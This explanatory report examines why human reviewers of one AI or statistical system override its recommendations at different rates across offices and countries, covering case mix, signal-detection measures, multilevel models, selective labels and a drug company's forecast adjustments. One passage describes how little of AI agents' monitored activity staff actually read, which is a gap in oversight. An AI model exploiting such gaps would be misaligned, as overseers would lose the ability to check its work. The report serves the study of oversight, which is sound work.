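# How human reviewers of the same AI system intervene differently across offices and countries

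## What it means for reviewers at different sites to intervene differently

Many organisations run one AI or statistical system for all their offices and have people in each office check its output. A drug company's software generates proposed sales forecasts for its country organisations, a hospital group's prescribing software warns doctors about risky doses, and a social media company's classifier flags posts for review teams in several languages. Reviewers can usually accept, change or reject the output. Firms and governments rely on them to catch the system's mistakes, so it matters whether reviewers in one place intervene as readily as those in another.

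An invented insurer uses one model to recommend whether to pay or investigate each claim. Reviewers in the Lyon office overturn 10% of the recommendations they see, and reviewers in Porto overturn 30%. Porto's reviewers may be more sceptical, or Lyon's more careless, but the difference could have other causes. Porto may have a harder *case mix* (the kinds and difficulty of cases that reach an office), or the model may do worse on Portuguese documents, which leaves more to correct. Porto may still use last year's version of the model. Reviewers in Lyon may have to give a written reason for every change, while those in Porto only have to click once. Local rules may forbid paying certain claims without an inspection, whatever the model recommends. One or two zealous reviewers may account for most of Porto's changes, or Porto may count corrected typing errors as changes while Lyon does not. And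 if each office reviewed only twenty claims, reviewers overturned two recommendations in Lyon and six in Porto, a difference that could be due to chance.

The answer matters to claimants because the same claim might succeed in one city and stall in the other. The insurer may be paying for needless corrections in Porto or letting mistakes through in Lyon, and it cannot tell which from the two percentages. A regulator who hears that a person reviews every decision needs to know whether that review provides the same safeguard in both offices.

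### The basic terms

A *system* here means the model or rule-based software whose output people review, including its version, settings and interface. A *recommendation* is any output that someone may accept or change, such as a forecast, price, alert, score or flag. A *reviewer* is a person with the authority to accept, change or reject a recommendation. A *site* is an office, hospital, review centre, country organisation or language community whose reviewers work under shared local conditions.

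An *intervention* is anything a reviewer does that makes the final decision differ from the recommendation. EU law requires that reviewers of high-risk AI be able to intervene, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page describes as the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The *override rate* is the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers change or reject. The *acceptance rate*, which some studies call adherence, is the share they follow, so the two rates add up to 100%. Both exclude recommendations that nobody reviewed.

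A *correct override* is an override of a recommendation that was wrong by some stated standard, such as a later audit of the claim. The standard has to be external because an override rate alone doesn't measure the quality of the reviewing. Suppose the insurer's model is wrong on 20 of every 100 claims in both offices. Lyon's ten overrides are all correct, so ten wrong decisions remain. Porto's thirty overrides catch 18 of the 20 errors but also overturn 12 recommendations that were right, which leaves 14 wrong decisions. Lyon ends up with fewer wrong decisions, but which office does better depends on whether a wrongly paid claim costs more than a needless investigation.

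The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists override frequency and error detection rate together as possible indicators of oversight in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Pairing them seems right. The checklist also treats a system as deficient in design if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, so an override rate like Porto's may be a reason to question the model's design before questioning anyone in Porto.

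### Accepting, editing, rejecting and ignoring

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a clinician can respond to a recommendation: accept it, modify it or reject it. Modifications are hard to compare across sites because offices may record them differently. If an insurer's model recommends paying €1,000 and the reviewer pays €950, one office may record an acceptance and another an override. For forecasts and prices, which reviewers can change by any amount, the size of the changes therefore matters as well as their frequency.

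Ignoring a recommendation is harder to detect, because a reviewer who never reads it may reach the same answer independently. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians in one US hospital system chose treatments for four sepsis patients each, one without AI advice and three with it. The researchers had picked cases where the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had historically done. Clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time when they saw the advice and 33% of the time when they didn't, so most of what a log would record as acceptance was probably coincidence. From transcripts of the clinicians thinking aloud, the researchers judged that seven of the 24 never let the advice influence a decision and that twelve negotiated with it, for instance by using the recommended drug but not the recommended fluids.

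*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) classifies decision-makers by what they would do under each possible recommendation. In its hiring example, the software may recommend hiring, recommend against hiring, or give no recommendation. A decision-maker who would decide the same way in all three situations *ignores* the software. One who would hire on a positive recommendation and refuse on a negative one *complies*, and one who would do the opposite of whichever recommendation is given *defies* it. The remaining type decides differently when there is a recommendation than when there is none, whatever the recommendation is. Each real applicant shows the decision in only one of the three situations, so ordinary logs cannot separate compliance from coincidental agreement. Lyon's low override rate could come from staff who trust the model or from staff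 who have stopped reading its recommendations.

Reasons differ as well as actions. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five kinds:

- the clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not have (context);
- the clinician has the same information and disagrees (judgment);
- the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools to act now (workflow);
- a local protocol takes precedence (protocol);
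- the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice (capability).

This framework is a proposal, and clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so anyone who uses it has to infer the kind of override from patterns. It is still useful for comparing sites because workflow and protocol depend at least as much on the workplace as on the person. Either could raise one site's override rate even if its reviewers judge cases exactly as their colleagues elsewhere do. The framework also covers a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without weighing them, which would appear on a dashboard as strong agreement.

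Sites can also differ in when reviewers intervene. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes real-time oversight, when a person can step in before the output takes effect, from audits after the decision. If Lyon checks every claim before the letter goes out and Porto checks only claims that customers contest, Porto will probably overturn a larger share of the claims it reviews, since contested claims are most likely to contain mistakes. Comparing these rates requires cases that can be counted. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes case-by-case decisions, such as those in purchasing and delivery, from continuous control, as in autonomous driving, where there may be no obvious unit for calculating a rate.

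### Checking that the sites have the same system

Sites that use the same product may receive different recommendations. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) examined Medi-Span, a commercial database that triggers warnings about drug orders. The test uses fictitious patients and unsafe orders and counts how many orders trigger the right warning. In its factory configuration, with every warning switched on, the product scored 94%. Hospitals that used it in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. For drugs unsuitable at the patient's age, the factory configuration caught every unsafe order, while hospitals caught 22% on average. Hospitals can choose which alerts to use, and Co and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to these choices. The brand of the surrounding record system accounted for about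 0.1% of the variation. Two hospitals that switch on different warnings could therefore have very different override rates even with the same doctors.

The display can differ too. In *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases*, five University of California health systems adapted one alert about the flow of anaesthetic gas. Three set the trigger at 0.7 litres per minute and two at 1 litre. One system showed the alert in a pop-up window that staff had to dismiss before they could continue working in the record, while another showed it as a passive entry in a flow sheet.

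Local settings can change the model itself. Epic, a records company, sells hospitals a sepsis model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each health system chooses the score that triggers an alert and can have the predictors reweighted to suit its own patients, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Reviewers' tasks would still differ between sites if the settings were the same. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from other patients ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across institutions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Staff at sites where the model performs worse have more wrong alerts to dismiss, so a higher override rate there could be a sign of good reviewing.

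Two versions of a system can be similarly accurate overall and still score the same people differently. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models for a selective US university, one trained on a single admissions cycle and the other on two. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they put 73% of 19,545 applicants in different score bands on a ten-point scale. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores for each applicant, chosen at random. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is reassuring about the officers' independence, but it makes override rates harder to interpret. The scores in this study were a rough signal, with no threshold for admission. Where a score does amount to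 a recommendation, reviewers who decide the same way whatever the score will agree with one version more often than the other, so a change of version will change their override rate even if their decisions stay the same.

Before comparing two sites, one has to establish that they ran the same version of the system over the same dates, with the same thresholds, language, display and input data. Dates are easy to overlook, but according to the EDPS checklist, an update can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete. If one site updates in March and the other in June, their reviewers may intervene differently between those updates for that reason alone.

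### The step at which one measures

Several people often handle a recommendation in turn. OPERAM, a trial in four European hospitals, each in a different country, tested medication reviews for older patients who take many drugs. Software compared each patient's drugs with STOPP/START, a list of criteria for medicines that older people should stop or start. A physician and a pharmacist then discarded the software's signals that did not fit the patient. They discussed the remaining signals with the patient, then with the attending physician, and passed some decisions on to the family doctor.

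Huibers, Sallevelt and colleagues (2022), in *Hospital physicians' and older patients' agreement with individualised STOPP/START-based medication optimisation recommendations*, followed the discussion stage at the Dutch hospital, the only one of the four that recorded it systematically. Patient and physician both agreed to 61% of 371 recommendations, but the physician and pharmacist had already screened out some signals before this stage. If, for illustration, they passed on 40 of every 100 signals, about 24 would survive both stages. The "acceptance rate" could then be 40% for the first stage, 61% for the second, or 24% overall. Not all of the remaining 39% at the discussion stage reflects professional disagreement. The most common documented reason was that the patient said no, and for stomach-acid drugs nearly a third of the non-agreements were decisions left to the family doctor, who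 could still accept or reject the recommendation.

Comparing rates that count different units can be just as misleading. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* reports that in OPERAM about 62% of the patients to whom the criteria applied had at least one recommendation implemented, and calls this an improvement on SENATOR, a similar trial, where the figure was about 15%. But the SENATOR figure is the share of recommendations that were implemented. A patient with six recommendations, one of which was implemented, counts as a success on the first measure and as one success in six on the second. The doctors in OPERAM may well have been more receptive, but that can't be established from these two figures.

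Override rates also depend on whether they count recommendations that reviewers could not override. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), who all work for the medical company Baxter, report in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* that staff overrode 96.4% of alerts from pumps that deliver drugs into the bloodstream. They exclude "hard" alerts, which block the infusion until someone reprograms it or stops using the safety software. Adding those roughly 290,000 alerts to the denominator lowers the rate to about 90%, with no change in what staff did.

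### Why the evidence comes mostly from older systems

Most research that compares sites is about statistical forecasts, price recommendations and rule-based software like these pumps. Such systems sent comparable output to many places, often in several countries, and logged what people did with it. Souza and colleagues drew on 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Fixed rules also make it fairly easy to verify that two sites received the same alert for the same input. The EDPS counts both rule-based software and AI as automated decision-making, and the two can look much alike to a reviewer.

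Workload, authority to say no, local protocol and the effort an override takes all depend on people and workplaces, so their effects probably carry over to current language models and agents. Deference to what the screen shows seems to carry over as well. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI judges flagged faults in AI-generated video advertisements and five reviewers decided which findings to keep. The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about how the product looked, although only 46% of that judge's flags matched labels from reviewers who could not see them. Seeing the flags also brought reviewers' marking rates closer together. When the findings were hidden, one of two reviewers marked far fewer scenes than the other. When they were shown, the same person marked 59% of scenes, compared with 64% for colleagues. Very few reviewers took part, but the results suggest that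 two sites could have matching override rates because both follow the same mistaken flags.

Override rates should not carry over to language models. A model may word its answer differently each time for the same case, and a reviewer who rewrites half a paragraph has neither clearly accepted nor clearly rejected it. With agents, the larger obstacle is that people see little of the work, whereas a nurse at the bedside receives every pump alert. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's reporting that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which staff read about 50. An override rate from those 50 would describe only what the monitors and earlier filters had let through, and two offices that read different selections could have very different rates even if their reviewers judged the same way.

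## How to tell a difference between sites from a difference in cases

An override rate combines three quantities, and only two of them describe the reviewers. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and f the share of right recommendations that they override. Then:

override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Reviewers correctly override a share e·h of all recommendations and needlessly override a share (1 − e)·f. Suppose the invented insurer also has offices in Ghent and Turin, where reviewers behave identically and override 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In Ghent the model is wrong on 5% of claims, so the override rate is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%. In Turin it is wrong on 20% of claims, so the override rate is 24%. Someone who saw only these two rates could wrongly conclude that Turin's reviewers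 are much more willing to intervene.

Equal override rates don't mean that two offices review equally well, either. In Graz and Malmö the model is wrong on 10% of claims. Graz's reviewers override 90% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, which comes to 13.5% of all recommendations. Malmö's reviewers don't read the files and override 13.5% at random. Out of 1,000 claims, Graz ends up with about 55 wrong decisions (10 missed errors and 45 needless overrides) and Malmö with about 208. Without review, each office would have 100, so Malmö's reviewers make its decisions worse overall.

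| Office | Wrong recommendations (e) | Wrong ones overridden (h) | Right ones overridden (f) | Override rate | Overrides that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent | 5% | 80% | 10% | 13.5% | 30% |
| Turin | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% | 67% |
| Graz | 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% | 67% |
| Malmö | 10% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 10% |

An insurer that audited only its overridden claims would learn the figures in the last column, which also depend on e. The reviewers in Turin and Ghent are equally good, but two thirds of Turin's overrides are correct, compared with fewer than a third of Ghent's, because Turin's reviewers have more errors to find.

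Researchers who study AI advice use other names for the same quantities. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) divides decisions into corrective overriding, detrimental overriding, correct adherence and detrimental adherence, according to whether the recommendation was right and whether the reviewer followed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, counts 13 studies that measured over-reliance (1 − h in the notation here) and eight that measured under-reliance (f).

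Even h and f depend partly on the cases. If Ghent's wrong recommendations come from misread decimal points and Turin's from skilfully forged repair bills, Turin will have the lower h even if the same people review both sites' cases. Comparing h between sites therefore assumes that the errors at each site are about equally hard to spot.

### Ability to spot errors and readiness to intervene

Reviewers can raise h without getting any better at finding errors, simply by overriding more of everything, but this raises f too. Signal detection theory separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. In this theory, every recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer overrides whatever exceeds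 some threshold of suspicion. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, two numbers describe the reviewer:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The distance between the two curves, d′, measures how well reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones. It is 0 for Malmö and 2.9 for Graz. The threshold, c, is lower when reviewers are more willing to override.

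Two offices could both have a d′ of 2 while one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other −0.5. The office with the higher threshold would override 69% of wrong recommendations and 7% of right ones, while the other would override 93% and 31%. If 10% of the system's recommendations were wrong, the offices would override 13% and 37% of all recommendations, although they are equally good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

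By the same calculation, reviewers in Lyon and Porto seem to recognise errors about equally well, but Porto's act on much weaker suspicions. In the earlier example, Lyon's reviewers overrode half of the model's errors and none of its correct recommendations, while Porto's overrode 90% and 15%. Because z(0) is infinite, analysts commonly add half a case to each count and one to each total. With that correction, and assuming each office reviewed 100 claims, 20 of which contained model errors, d′ is about 2.5 in Lyon and 2.2 in Porto. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few errors. The thresholds are much further apart, at 1.25 in Lyon and −0.08 in Porto.

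*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people had formed a judgment and the AI then disagreed, they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right. Treating these as the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f gives a d′ of only about 0.43. The AI was wrong in roughly 38% of these disagreements, so people overrode it in about 71% of them, and most of those overrides rejected a correct answer. Many of the participants were laypeople recruited online, so trained reviewers may do better.

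The tasks differed in whether people would have benefited more from better judgment or from a different threshold for accepting advice. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so people would have done better by accepting more advice. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive, and were right 88% of the time against the AI's 84%. Berger and colleagues calculate that changing the threshold would have helped little in that task, and that people needed to get better at telling good advice from bad. An organisation that finds different override rates at two sites also has to choose between retraining reviewers and telling them when to act.

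The display alone can shift a reviewer's threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI recommendation, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. All three designs that showed a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people required before accepting a theme, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the c scale. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds were no different. The study measured the threshold for accepting a theme, not for overriding the AI, so the numbers don't transfer directly. But it shows how two sites with different screens could end up with equally able reviewers who have different thresholds.

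Sites may differ in what they count as wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker include unfair outputs among the errors that reviewers should catch, and point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If two countries choose different standards, e will differ between them even for identical recommendations. An auditor would have to apply one standard to both countries, or report the results under each.

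### Adjusting for the cases

Analysts can allow for case mix simply by comparing sites on one kind of case at a time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 4% of the alerts in emergency care, 14% on inpatient wards and 52% in family and internal medicine. Two hospitals could both have these rates and still differ overall. If 80% of one hospital's alerts came from inpatient wards and 20% from family and internal medicine, it would override 22% of them, while a hospital with the opposite mix would override 44%. An analyst can remove this difference by averaging the two departments' rates with the same weights for each hospital. Equal weights, for instance, give 33% for both.

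The result also depends on which categories the analyst adjusts for, however. In the same data, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients whose records showed an earlier drug of this type, and the published counts imply about 4% for everyone else. Family doctors may override more alerts because they renew drugs that their patients already take, in which case the gap between specialties mostly reflects differences in patients. The gap may also reflect how family doctors practise. Adjusting for specialty removes both effects from the comparison.

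*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* addresses the same problem in doctors' use of scans. It separates two reasons why some doctors scan more often than others, which are that their patients stand to benefit more and that they are more inclined to test any given patient.

When analysts need to adjust for many characteristics, they use regression, which can change the results drastically. *Hospital performance comparison of inpatient fall rates* (Bernet, Everink and colleagues, 2022) compared how often patients fell in 138 Swiss hospitals, using data on 35,998 patients. Before adjustment, 23 hospitals differed from the average, 20 of them for the worse. After adjustment for patients' age, dependence on care, earlier falls, medication and diagnoses, only two did. Differences in cases can also distort comparisons of override rates between insurance offices, because claims, like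 hospital patients, aren't randomly allocated.

Bernet and colleagues did not adjust for anything to do with how hospitals deliver care, since that would have removed part of what they wanted to compare. For overrides, the same approach means adjusting for what arrives with the case, such as its type, its severity and the language of the documents. If the aim is to measure everything that differs about a site, the analysis should not adjust for the time allowed per case or the effort an override takes. A second analysis can include them to try to explain the difference. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* put patients' severity scores and main complaints, types of alert, and doctors' specialties and ranks into a single model. This is sensible for predicting which alerts doctors will override, but in a comparison of sites, adjusting for doctors' ranks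 might remove part of the difference being measured.

Adjustment is rarely complete. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a set of guidelines for joint-replacement registers, warns that registers usually record only a few of the factors that matter, so it is reasonable to expect some bias to remain. The recorded factors may also mean different things at different sites. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes British hospital comparisons in which coding and admission practices could explain why patients' other illnesses seemed to have different effects at different hospitals. If Porto's staff mark half of all claims "complex" and Lyon's mark only the worst tenth, adjusting for complexity could make the comparison less fair. The hospital paper uses the term "case-mix adjustment fallacy" for attributing whatever difference remains after adjustment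 to quality of care.

Comparisons between sites also need to account for how long reviewers have used the system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe how people may come to defer to a system over time, tire of its alerts, or learn when to trust it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with such changes. Reviewers at a site in its third year with a system might intervene differently from those at a site in its first month for this reason alone, even if an analyst compares the sites over the same dates and on the same version.

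### Chance

Small samples can make sites look different by chance alone. If reviewers at a site override 20% of recommendations in the long run, about 95% of samples of 100 cases will show a rate between 12% and 28%. That range is two standard errors either side of 20%, and each standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 17.5% to 22.5%. Rankings exaggerate the problem because they draw attention to the extremes. Among twenty sites with the same long-run rate of 20% and 100 cases each, the lowest would typically show about 12% or 13% and the highest about 27% or 28%.

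Estimates of h are much less certain than override rates because they depend only on the wrong recommendations. In Ghent, 1,000 reviewed claims contain about 50 errors, so a true h of 80% could easily be measured as anything from 69% to 91%. Hospital registers have a similar problem. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* notes that failed joint replacements are rare and that hospitals perform very different numbers of operations, so the register holds far more information about some hospitals than others.

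These ranges also assume that the cases are independent. If one reviewer handled all 100, the sample would provide evidence about that person's habits but little about those of colleagues at the same site.

### A model with sites and reviewers

A multilevel logistic model handles cases, reviewers and sites together. It works with the odds of an override, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25. For each reviewed case:

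log(odds of an override) = β₀ + β·x + s + r

The characteristics of the case are in x, and β measures their influence. All cases at a site share the value s, which is positive if reviewers there override more than reviewers at the average site would on comparable cases. All of a reviewer's cases share r, the difference between that reviewer and colleagues at the same site. The model treats the s and r values as draws from two separate bell curves, with variances σ²(site) and σ²(reviewer). It also pulls the estimates for small sites towards the average, which protects against reading too much into a site with only twenty claims. *Using multi-level regression to determine associations and estimate causes and effects* (Aoyama, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains this kind of model for patients in hospitals, with doctors as a possible level in between.

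On its own, s includes any difference between sites in how often the system errs. An auditor who knows which recommendations were wrong can fit the model separately to the wrong and right ones to find how h and f differ between sites.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the remaining variation that lies between sites:

σ²(site) / [σ²(site) + σ²(reviewer) + π²/3]

The last term, about 3.29, is the variance that a logistic model assigns to individual cases. If the site variance is 0.5 and the reviewer variance is 1, sites account for about 10% of the variation and reviewers for about 21%.

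Few people can tell whether 10% is a lot. The *median odds ratio*, which *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* credits to Larsen and Merlo, turns the site variance into something easier to picture:

median odds ratio = exp(0.6745 · √(2σ²))

A site variance of 0.5 gives a median odds ratio of about 1.96. Suppose someone picks two sites at random and sends the same case to a typical reviewer at each. The odds of an override will be higher at one site than at the other, and in half of all such pairs they will be more than 1.96 times as high. If the site with the lower odds would override 20% of cases like this one, a site with 1.96 times the odds would override about 33%. A ratio of 1 would mean that the sites did not differ.

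Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Aoyama and colleagues cite a study of 79 Ontario hospitals that measured how often patients had a medical consultation with a physician before surgery and found a median odds ratio of 3.51. They take this to mean that one patient may be 3.51 times more likely to have a consultation than a similar patient at another hospital, but the ratio applies to the odds. If 20% of such patients have a consultation at one hospital, 3.51 times the odds corresponds to 47% at the other, a little over twice as many.

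Austin and Leckie, in *Extending the Median Odds Ratio (MOR), the Interval Odds Ratio (IOR)*, extend the measure to models with three levels, such as cases, reviewers and sites. With the variances above, the median odds ratio is 2.6 for two randomly chosen reviewers at the same site and 3.2 for two at different sites. In that organisation, the reviewer who gets a claim matters more than the office.

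Something similar may be true of doctors who depart from a test result. Schwedhelm, Rees and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and physician factors associated with Oncotype DX and adjuvant chemotherapy utilization*, studied breast cancer patients in New Hampshire who took a genetic test that scores the risk of the cancer returning. Guidelines recommend hormone treatment without chemotherapy for patients with low scores, but 6.4% of the 917 such patients received chemotherapy anyway. The intraclass correlation was 0.33 for physicians and 0.14 for hospitals, or median odds ratios of about 3.4 and 2.0. These figures come from separate models, so the one for physicians can include differences between hospitals. They also rest on only about 59 patients who had chemotherapy, and patients had a say in the decision. Large differences between doctors are therefore plausible, but it remains unclear how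 much the hospital adds.

### One team per site

If each site has only one team, no statistical model can separate the effect of the site from the effect of the team. Every case in Lyon has the same site effect and the same team effect, and the data depend only on their sum. Adding 0.3 to Lyon's site effect and subtracting 0.3 from its team effect would leave every predicted override unchanged. More cases from Lyon wouldn't help, because the same team would review them. A European hospital trial that had one review team per country has this problem, so its figures can't isolate an effect of country.

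Comparing several reviewers within each team shows how much individuals differ, and so whether the gap between Lyon and Porto is larger than one would expect from staffing two offices at random. But if Lyon's reviewers were all trained by the same person and have the same manager, their common habits will look like an effect of the place. To separate the effect of the team from that of the site, an organisation needs several teams at each site, or reviewers who move between sites or judge the other site's cases. Similarly, with only one office per country, a difference between countries could just as well be a difference between offices.

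### When nobody sees what would have happened

Measuring h and f requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, but an override often prevents anyone from finding out. If the insurer's model recommends investigating a claim and the reviewer pays it instead, nobody learns what an investigation would have uncovered. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for cases that screeners referred for investigation.

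The uncertainty can be large. Suppose the model recommends investigating 100 claims. Reviewers agree on 70, and investigators find that 14 of those claims were honest. Reviewers pay the other 30 without investigation. If all 30 were fraudulent, the reviewers caught none of the model's errors and overrode 35% of its correct recommendations. If all 30 were honest, they caught 30 of its 44 errors, or 68%, and overrode no correct recommendations. The insurer can't tell from its records which is true. The range of possible results widens as reviewers override more recommendations, so the insurer knows least about the sites with the highest override rates, which are likely to concern it most.

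*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows what can still be inferred when the decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks. In some settings, the data only narrow the answer to a range. Exact estimates require assuming that, among cases that look alike on record, the decision to reveal the outcome is unrelated to what the outcome would be. This assumption is hard to accept when the decision-makers are human reviewers, because their main value may be in noticing what the record leaves out.

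Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research on bail in which judges received cases almost at random and some released more defendants than others. Researchers could then observe outcomes for defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. This could work inside one insurance office that assigns claims to its reviewers at random. It is much less convincing between offices, because Portuguese claims are not randomly assigned to Lyon. The same paper mentions a method that records a missing outcome as negative when several decision-makers consistently reject a case. If applied to overrides, this method would count a mistake that a whole office makes as good judgment.

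Experts can also judge the missing cases. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which concerns predictions of patients' neurological outcomes, uses standard measures where the outcome is certain and experts' estimates of what would have happened where it is not. It treats these estimates as imperfect. A comparison of sites would also need estimates from experts who don't all share one site's habits.

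Occasionally, researchers can identify the system's errors without waiting to see how cases turn out. Lee and colleagues cite research on a child-welfare hotline whose software sometimes displayed an incorrect estimate of risk. The researchers knew which estimates were incorrect and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

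Some decisions have no correct answer, even in hindsight. Selective college admissions weigh several goals against one another, so e, h and f have no clear meaning there. Lee and colleagues randomised which of two models' scores the officers saw, so they could measure how far the score moved decisions without ruling on who was right. An organisation could run the same experiment at every site. Chance would decide which score was shown within each site, so a difference in applicants between sites could not be mistaken for an effect of the score. A site with more borderline applicants might still respond more strongly, because a score can more easily change a borderline decision.

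## Forecast adjustments in one drug company's country offices

Each month from October 2004 to October 2006, the Dutch drug company Organon sent computer-generated sales forecasts to its offices in more than thirty countries, where local managers could change them. Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, compared the software's forecasts with the managers' versions and with the sales that followed. Changing a forecast doesn't hide the outcome, as overriding a decision on an insurance claim can. The month's sales show which forecast was closer, unless a low forecast left pharmacies short of stock and so reduced sales.

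*What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2007) describes how a drug company's head office used software to forecast each product's sales up to 24 months ahead. Managers in countries including the United States, China, Peru, Algeria and Sweden received these forecasts and sent back their own. Part of their bonus depended on how successful their forecasts were.

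*What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) describes the software more fully. (An SKU, or stock keeping unit, is a single product as a warehouse counts it.) Every month the program refitted a range of standard methods to each product's sales and chose one that had recently forecast well. It used only past sales, and the managers knew this. A manager who had heard about a new tax law therefore had information that the software lacked. About 50 managers took part, in 35 to 37 countries, depending on the study.

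The managers' forecasts differed from the software's in about 90% of cases. With a rate that high, countries could not differ much in how often managers overrode the software, so Franses and Legerstee looked at how closely the two sets of forecasts moved together and how far apart they were.

### Measuring how closely a manager follows the model

For each product, they fitted a straight line through the monthly pairs of forecasts:

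manager's forecast = μ + λ × model's forecast + remainder

The slope, λ, is how much the manager's forecast rises on average when the model's forecast rises by one unit. With a λ of 1, the manager starts from the model's forecast and adds or subtracts an amount unrelated to it. With a λ of 0, the manager's forecasts don't move with the model's. A manager with a λ above 1 exaggerates the model's movements, and one with a negative λ tends to forecast lower when the model forecasts higher.

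Three invented managers receive the same forecasts:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 | 120 | 140 | |
| Anna | 110 | 130 | 150 | 1 |
| Bruno | 130 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Clara | 122 | 130 | 138 | 0.4 |

All three forecast 130 on average, 10 more than the model. Anna adds 10 to the model's forecast every month, Bruno forecasts 130 whatever the model predicts, and Clara changes her forecast by less than half as much as the model's forecast changes.

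Legerstee, Franses and Paap point out in *Do experts incorporate statistical model forecasts and should they?* (2011) that λ can also be high because managers and the model agree by coincidence, since both may work from the same past sales.

The estimate of the slope λ can also be very imprecise, since no product has more than 25 months of data. If the model's forecasts for a steady product typically vary by 2% around their average, while the manager's own additions vary by 20%, the standard error of λ over 25 months is 20 / (2 × √25) = 2. A manager who builds on the model could easily have an estimated λ of −1 or 3.

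### How much the country offices differed

Franses and Legerstee averaged the results over all products of one category in one country. This gave them 171 country-and-category combinations with enough data for forecasts one month ahead:

| | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1.0 | 1.7 |
| Relative adjustment | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 24.3 |

For forecasts six months ahead, λ averaged 0.32 and ranged from −7.2 to 1.6. The text of the 2007 report swaps the one-month and six-month averages, but its table is probably right, because Legerstee and colleagues also give an average of about 0.4 from the later article on one-month forecasts. A λ of −7.2 is hard to explain except as a badly estimated slope. Some of the spread in the one-month values must also be noise, particularly for combinations that contain only one product.

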